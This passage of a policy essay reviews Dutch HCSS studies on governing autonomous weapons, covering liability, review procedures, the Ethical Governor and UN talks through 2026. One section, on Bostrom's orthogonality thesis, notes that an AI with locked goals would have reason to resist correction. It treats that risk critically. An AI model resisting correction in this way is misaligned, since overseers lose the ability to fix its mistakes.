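Chavannes and colleagues describe a version with two levels of liability. Fully autonomous lethal weapons would fall under strict liability, so the Netherlands would owe the families compensation even if nobody was at fault. Semi-autonomous and non-lethal systems would fall under negligence rules, and the families would have to show that someone had been careless.

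The main objection is that no international system of tort law exists, and states have little reason to create one that lets people sue them. Boutin thinks strict liability for states would require a new treaty, which looks unlikely. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not even agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The two-level version also gives states a motive to describe their weapons as semi-autonomous, which is easy to do if autonomy is a software setting.

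Under **contract law**, the army could write humanitarian obligations into its contract with the manufacturer, as the Montreux Document recommends for private military companies, and take action if the manufacturer failed to meet them. But the manufacturer would owe only what the contract specifies. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal also warn that this approach could reduce a human rights violation to a breach of contract. The families would not normally be parties to the contract, so any damages might go to the army that fired the weapon.

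The law could give machines legal personhood, as it already does companies, so that they could hold rights and obligations without being considered human. The European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider a similar "electronic" status for civilian robots, so that victims could claim compensation once they had shown that a robot's behaviour caused their loss. But a company acts through people and has money, whereas the munition owned nothing and was destroyed when it exploded. Somebody else would have to fund its liabilities, and lawmakers could make that party liable directly.

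In March 2019, Australia presented the CCW expert group with a **"system of control"** meant to prevent accidents and show who was responsible at each stage. Chavannes and colleagues count eight stages, from the policy and legal framework to the final use of force. In between, the armed forces test the weapon, review its legality, train its users and set rules for its deployment. In the bus case, investigators could go back through the stages to find out who had accepted the test results and who had approved the munition for use in a valley with civilian traffic.

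Australia had an interest in this approach. In a statement looking ahead to the 2019 talks, its mission in Geneva (*CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*) called a ban premature and wanted discussions to reflect how modern armed forces exercise control. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal found the model very useful for locating accountability, but thought it too early to conclude that it solved the problem. They questioned how far states could impose such controls on private manufacturers and asked what would have to change for software that keeps learning.

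Sanders (2024), a former Australian army legal officer, raises a more basic objection in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. She points out that the system's stages, of which she counts nine, including an evaluation after use, largely describe what a modern military already does when it buys and uses weapons. An army can therefore adopt the system with little effort and change nothing. The system also doesn't specify how well a machine must perform at each stage, or which legal judgements people must make themselves. She also worries that accountability becomes diffuse, with everyone assuming that legal compliance is someone else's job.

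### The expert session of June 2019

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal put these questions to the session's four groups through the following fictional scenarios.

| Scenario | Dilemma | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Killerbot" | A Russian officer in Syria can send his men into tunnels after an ISIS leader, or send an armed autonomous crawler that nobody can contact once it is inside | Split: some would send it, others expected it to fail, and most were somewhere in between |
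| "Testbed" | The US and a manufacturer press the Dutch government to test an armed autonomous drone on the island of Vlieland and deploy such systems quickly | The groups wanted more testing, since a controlled trial doesn't represent combat |
| "Defend" | Exhausted Dutch soldiers in the Central African Republic can guard their own camp, or rely on Danish robots with lethal lasers whose triggers they don't know | The groups rejected the robots as described but disagreed about how much training or information would make them acceptable |
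| "Back to basic" | NATO can defend the city of Narva with guns that fire automatically at aircraft crossing the Russian border | Broad agreement to deploy the guns, with some dispute about keeping a person in the loop |

(The study places Narva in Lithuania, but it is in Estonia.)

The participants were most comfortable with a defensive weapon whose rules NATO had explained to Russia in advance. One group even thought it would be unethical not to use it. They were least comfortable with a machine hunting a man in tunnels where it might encounter civilians or find him surrendering. One group accepted civilian deaths there but didn't say how many would be too many. It relied on the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect of achieving a good end.

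The session is useful evidence of the reasons that informed people give. It also revealed the practical problem of how allied forces can work alongside one another's machines, which the authors took up. But the scenarios differ in too many ways to show why the participants answered as they did. "Back to basic" has a defensive weapon, aircraft as targets and a warned opponent, and "Killerbot" has none of these. The participants also hardly discussed ethics in "Back to basic" and kept comparing the guns with familiar air-defence systems, so familiarity may explain part of their agreement. The published summaries don't record their votes, and as invited experts they don't represent the Dutch public or the army.

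The authors infer from the session that people hold machines to a higher standard than soldiers. Their main evidence is that participants saw the crawler's 0.05% error rate in facial recognition as a major problem. That rate, one error in 2,000, was measured in a safe environment, and the scenario gives no comparable figure for the soldiers. The participants may simply have doubted that the rate would hold in a dark tunnel.

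### Recommendations to the Dutch army

The study ends with seven strategic and ten operational recommendations. The guiding principle is "ethics by design", which means that the army considers ethics and humanitarian law from the moment it decides what a system is for and throughout design, manufacture and testing. Operators and supervisors should take part from the beginning so that the controls suit them. The study also recommends new manuals after major software updates, common standards with allies and more openness with the public.

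The study recommends that engineers program basic rules of engagement that embed the principles of humanitarian law, and let commanders add rules for each mission. This fits badly with its argument elsewhere that proportionality and distinction depend on context that machines handle poorly. Engineers could program firm limits, such as a ban on firing outside a set area, but following such limits is not the same as weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

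The authors recommend a "culture of shared accountability" among everyone involved in a system's life cycle. By accountability they mean that people can explain and justify their conduct at all times, which is broader than legal accountability. Rademaker and colleagues later warned that sharing responsibility and accountability with private companies would be harder to manage as more military technology came from civilian industry.

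Shared accountability on its own would probably spread responsibility too thinly. After the bus strike, the developer could point to the army's tests, the testers to the commander and the commander to the legal review. The study also recommends, less prominently, that the army agree with contractors in advance who is legally and morally responsible for accidents, and that it settle command responsibility before every deployment. These two measures are a better safeguard. If named people were responsible for particular decisions, an investigation could establish who had failed, or that nobody had.

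Even then, the families might receive only an explanation. None of the 17 recommendations includes compensation from the Dutch state for victims of an accident that is nobody's fault. Chavannes and colleagues come closer in the governance paper, where they suggest that states could accept compensation mechanisms while they negotiate wider rules for the weapons.

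## Options for governing autonomous weapons

While the ethics study advises one army on how to build and use its machines, Chavannes and colleagues consider in the governance paper what governments could do together. Because the UN talks on "meaningful human control" had stalled, they suggest treating human control as one of several measures and choosing the others with each government's incentives in mind.

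Campaign groups and some governments object on principle to letting an algorithm decide to kill. In 2019, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Pakistan and Venezuela were among the states interested in a full ban. The US government emphasised that autonomy might make strikes more accurate. Smaller states that can't compete with advanced armies tend to favour strict rules, partly because they fear that faster weapons will make conflicts escalate. The US, France, the UK and China had already invested in the technology and were watching their rivals do the same. Some technology companies had withdrawn from weapons projects to protect their reputations but still had good commercial reasons to develop components with civilian uses. Chavannes and colleagues infer that advanced states might accept limits on using these weapons but would resist limits on research.

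They therefore propose a mix of measures across a weapon's life cycle, which they divide here into production, proliferation, deployment and use. Framework-based measures, such as human control and Australia's "system of control", assign responsibilities across the cycle. Legal measures range from a ban to war torts, and technological measures constrain the weapon itself or the way engineers design it. Most of these measures can be combined. For example, a legal review can catch a bad design before the weapon enters service, while compensation helps only after someone has been hurt.

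### A ban or better reviews

If a total ban stopped every army from using autonomous weapons, nobody would have to decide whether they offend the public conscience or who is responsible for their mistakes. But it would also rule out any future machine that distinguished civilians from combatants better than soldiers do. A ban would need wide agreement on a new treaty, and Chavannes and colleagues noted that the idea was already less prominent in the UN talks. A ban that used the ethics study's definition would also cover ship defences like Aegis, which navies are very unlikely to give up.

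States could improve Article 36 reviews without a new treaty because the duty to review new weapons already exists. It applies early in a weapon's development and covers a state's other international obligations as well as humanitarian law. But few states have made the review a formal part of their procedures, and those that carry it out disclose little. Software that keeps learning after its trials is also a problem for reviewers. It is unclear whether the duty covers software that helps choose targets but isn't itself a weapon. This question has become more pressing since armies began using such systems in Gaza and Iran.

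The paper goes too far in attributing part of this uncertainty to a lack of guidelines, including from the ICRC. The ICRC published a general guide to weapons reviews in 2006, and the paper's bibliography lists an ICRC article on the subject from that year. States did lack guidance on machine learning. A more serious limit is that Article 36 binds only parties to the protocol. Neither the US nor Israel is one, although the US reviews new weapons under its own policy. Each government also reviews its own weapons, and no outside body checks the result.

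### Measures for engineers and machines

**Codes of conduct** are meant to reach the private companies that do much of the development. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, has published principles for "ethically aligned design". Chavannes and colleagues warn that existing codes may not make clear engineers' responsibilities when they build an autonomous system, and that many developers overlook flaws in their training data. They want defence ministries to set clear requirements and contractors to revise their codes to match.

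Later in the paper, "code of conduct" means something more demanding, a manual for a particular context that lists technical requirements and states who is responsible for what. This second kind is more promising because an army can refuse to pay for a product that doesn't meet its specification, while a company can ignore a statement of values with few consequences.

**Explainable AI** could strengthen whatever human control an army chooses to keep. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was already working on it in 2019. But like the 99.9% score discussed earlier, it can make an operator trust a wrong answer more.

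The **Ethical Governor** is a separate algorithm that checks a weapon's proposed strike in two steps:

1. Does the strike meet the requirements of international humanitarian law?
2. If so, does it follow from the operational orders?

If either answer is no, the governor prevents the weapon from locking on to the target. The first check blocks an unlawful strike even if a commander ordered it, and the second blocks a lawful strike that nobody ordered. The governor works at machine speed, which a human supervisor can't match, and armies could add it to existing systems, including unarmed ones used in targeting. Its supporters argue that it might judge legality better than people do. That claim comes from work by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech, who developed the idea of the governor, so it is not an independent assessment.

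The main difficulty, according to Chavannes and colleagues, is that somebody must first translate the law into code. As with the rules of engagement that the ethics study recommends programming, this is feasible for firm limits but much harder for proportionality. The governor also depends on accurate target identification. If the weapon's sensors misidentify two buses as troop carriers and the governor relies on the same data, it will approve the strike. A governor with its own sensors would be a better safeguard, though it might make the same mistake. In its current form, the governor is suited to being an extra check on a weapon that people already supervise, and Chavannes and colleagues call for more research before anyone adopts it.

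### Orthogonality and fixed goals

One of the paper's proposals is to give weapons "ethical goal functions", which are machine-readable statements of what a system should achieve. Under the proposal, people would write these functions within legal, ethical and military guidelines, and the system must never be able to change them. The paper reports that researchers are working towards this by "applying 'orthogonality'" in military algorithms, and cites a 2012 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

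According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could accompany more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system could want something trivial or terrible. The thesis opposes the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it.

The thesis supports part of the paper's case, because if good goals don't come with intelligence, people have to supply them. It also fits a sensible division of labour in which officials decide what a system is for and engineers decide how it achieves that. But the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so engineers can't apply it as they would a design technique. It gives no method for writing a goal correctly or making a system keep it, and it allows for a very capable weapon with a disastrous goal just as readily as one with a humane goal.

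Bostrom's article also makes the paper's demand for unchangeable goals look riskier. He argues that advanced agents with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as preserving the goals they already have. Such a system might well keep its goal function, but it would also have a reason to resist correction if the programmers had made a mistake. Chavannes and colleagues want people to stay in charge of the goals, which requires a system that accepts changes from authorised people and nobody else, rather than one whose goals never change.

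This was largely irrelevant to the weapons of 2020, because a munition that searches for armoured vehicles doesn't choose its own ends. It fails when it misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, and even a perfectly humane goal wouldn't prevent that. A neural network trained on examples may not even have a separate component where engineers could write the goal and lock it.

### The workshop and the recommendations

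The experts who met at HCSS on 2 December 2019 came from ministries, armed forces, non-governmental organisations, industry and research institutions. The organisers divided them into mixed groups and mainly asked whether the solutions in the position paper were the only ones, how they fit the incentives of the main actors, and which looked most feasible. In more detailed prompts, the organisers asked what "regulation" was supposed to prevent, and which stages of the life cycle needed human control and which only human oversight.

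Chavannes and colleagues drew five insights:

- Existing law already covers autonomous weapons, but states need to clarify how it applies.
- Better compliance with that law is the main opportunity, especially through Article 36 reviews.
- Because private companies do so much of the work, governments also need non-legal measures, such as codes of conduct and the Ethical Governor.
- Countries like the Netherlands can develop national standards and promote them abroad. The authors point out that China was leading the drafting of facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.
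- Policymakers need to understand the technology better.

Only in the first of these points do the authors explicitly attribute a view to workshop attendees, saying that "many participants" thought relevant legal frameworks exist. The authors produced the list after their own analysis, which also drew on the literature. They don't report how many participants disagreed, or whether anyone argued for a ban. The workshop is therefore fair evidence that a number of informed people thought existing law was a reasonable basis, and weak evidence of a consensus on the other four points.

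The ten recommendations are the authors' own. They divide them into domestic and international measures, which pursue three broad aims.

| Aim | At home | Abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance with the law | Check compliance and publish up-to-date guidelines on how humanitarian law applies | Clarify how existing regimes apply and promote Article 36 reviews |
| Standards | Define what each technology is for and set codes of conduct for contractors; keep retesting systems against the conditions of use | Turn national doctrine into international standards; form a "coalition of the willing" that shares practices and testing costs |
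| Knowledge and openness | Improve policymakers' technical literacy; involve military personnel more closely | Share lessons with other states and the public; support an international community of experts |

Most of this is practical, and the Netherlands could start on the domestic measures on its own. The international proposals are less convincing. The paper blames poor compliance partly on a lack of political will, and a coalition of the willing leaves out the states that lack it. Common standards might still influence those states through trade, if companies have to meet them to sell to coalition members.

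### Is existing law enough?

On its website, HCSS summarised the paper as finding that the current regime "is sufficient to address the risks and threats" of autonomous weapons, though it needed strengthening. The paper is more cautious, but one of its headings states that existing regulation "suffices". This is hard to reconcile with its earlier chapter on the problems with that regulation, where the authors find it unclear whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law and who would be accountable if they didn't.

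The two positions are compatible if the gaps are only in clarity. A manual could explain how precaution applies to a munition that searches for an hour before it strikes. But the compensation that war torts would provide for lawful accidents would require new law rather than clarification, whatever the general approach is called.

Chavannes and her co-authors present clarification as a way around the deadlock over a treaty, but an interpretation that binds every government would require much the same negotiation. If governments interpret the same rule differently, a Dutch guideline settles its meaning only for the Netherlands.

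When Chavannes and her colleagues plotted the proposed solutions along the weapons' life cycle, they noticed "an apparent gap" at the proliferation stage, where export controls apply. They had already explained that this stage matters because a small civilian drone can become a weapon once someone adds facial recognition software, and sellers can transfer software through cloud computing without shipping anything. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, relies on voluntary information sharing, and Chavannes and her colleagues thought its list of controlled items needed continual adjustment.

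None of the ten recommendations mentions export controls. The call to clarify "existing international regimes" could include them, but the example given is Article 36. In the published insights, export controls appear only as an example of law that already applies, although the workshop prompts included the questions of which stages lacked solutions and whether that was a problem. The omission matters because reviews and codes of conduct restrain the army that adopts them but do little about a militia that buys a drone and downloads the software. Updating the Wassenaar list would have been an obvious additional recommendation, well suited to a trading country like the Netherlands.

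### The case for new rules

A year after the governance paper, Sauer argued in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) for a legally binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. He agrees that this is difficult because it requires new diplomatic language and states are reluctant to give up a military advantage while arms control is in decline. But he thinks the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits, which makes regulation imperative. Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, belongs to ICRAC, which co-founded the campaign against autonomous weapons.

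Chavannes and colleagues would reply that lawmakers can't precisely define a technology whose capabilities are still largely unknown, and that states worried about slowing their own innovation won't sign a new treaty. Better weapons reviews could prevent some harm in the meantime. This is a good argument for starting with existing law, but a weaker one for relying on it alone.

Sauer's case is hardest to answer on strategic risks. If two navies each deploy a defensive system that their own lawyers have properly approved, the systems could still react to each other faster than either command can intervene. A legal review examines one state's weapon, so it is poorly suited to a danger that arises between two states. The governance paper itself lists unintended escalation among its concerns, and shared rules would address it more directly.

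The ICRC (2026) cites landmines as a precedent, since states first restricted mines that their victims set off and later prohibited anti-personnel mines altogether. It warns that without clear limits, practice may erode existing protections. The precedent is imperfect because the US, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left it because of the threat from Russia. Limits on autonomous weapons may also be harder to verify, since inspectors can recognise a mine, but a drone's autonomy may depend on a software setting.

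Governments have options between a total ban and no new rules. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) proposes an instrument that would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict the others. For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Blanchard and Goussac interviewed government representatives from every UN regional group and found that states weigh many considerations in private but seldom voice them in the talks, which makes the debate look like a simple choice for or against a treaty.

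### The UN talks since 2020

The talks started moving again in 2023, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave the expert group a new task. According to a CCW meeting document (2025), the group was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a treaty or something weaker. The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 to 2026 and led the drafting of a "rolling text", which it revised from session to session.

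The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Software that recommends targets and leaves the attack to people would fall outside this description.

Support for negotiations grew. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 70 parties to the convention. The organisation is the research arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, but it bases its count on public statements.

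On 4 September 2026, the group adopted its final report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, as announcing that 128 states had agreed. That is the convention's entire membership, so the figure probably means that no party blocked the text, not that all 128 endorsed it. The international law blog EJIL: Talk! subtitled its post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the doubt is reasonable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. In a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate says that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not become the basis for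 a binding instrument.

The convention's review conference had to make the decision in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked states to agree on a mandate for a new protocol, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument by the conference's midpoint. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

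Chavannes and colleagues correctly predicted that major powers would resist new law. Their other explanation, that unclear definitions hold up lawmaking, looks weaker now because the parties agreed on a text that characterises the weapons but still did not agree to negotiate a treaty. This suggests that the main obstacle is political.

The UN General Assembly offers another route because it decides by majority vote. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and held informal consultations in 2025. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding. States could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with landmines, but the main military powers might not take part.

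### The Dutch role

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the expert group throughout its last mandate and presented its final report to the review conference's preparatory committee, according to a UN transcript. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Netherlands called the September text a breakthrough. The Netherlands also helped fund Blanchard and Goussac's study, which recommends that states build on the rolling text, so its endorsement of Dutch diplomacy is not entirely disinterested.

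Chavannes and colleagues recommended that the Netherlands take this kind of leading role, but the resemblance doesn't show that officials were following their advice. The researchers preferred to clarify existing law and promote technical standards, whereas the Dutch chair spent three years drafting elements that could become a treaty.

The Netherlands has also worked on military AI outside the UN. In February 2023 it co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with South Korea in The Hague. HCSS now lists a global commission of the same name among its programmes. The summits cover military AI in general, so they can address the targeting software that the rolling text's definition excludes, but their declarations are not binding. Blanchard and Goussac think states may be missing an opportunity to connect the two discussions. They recommend that policy on autonomous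 weapons take account of the risks these weapons share with other uses of AI in decisions to use force.
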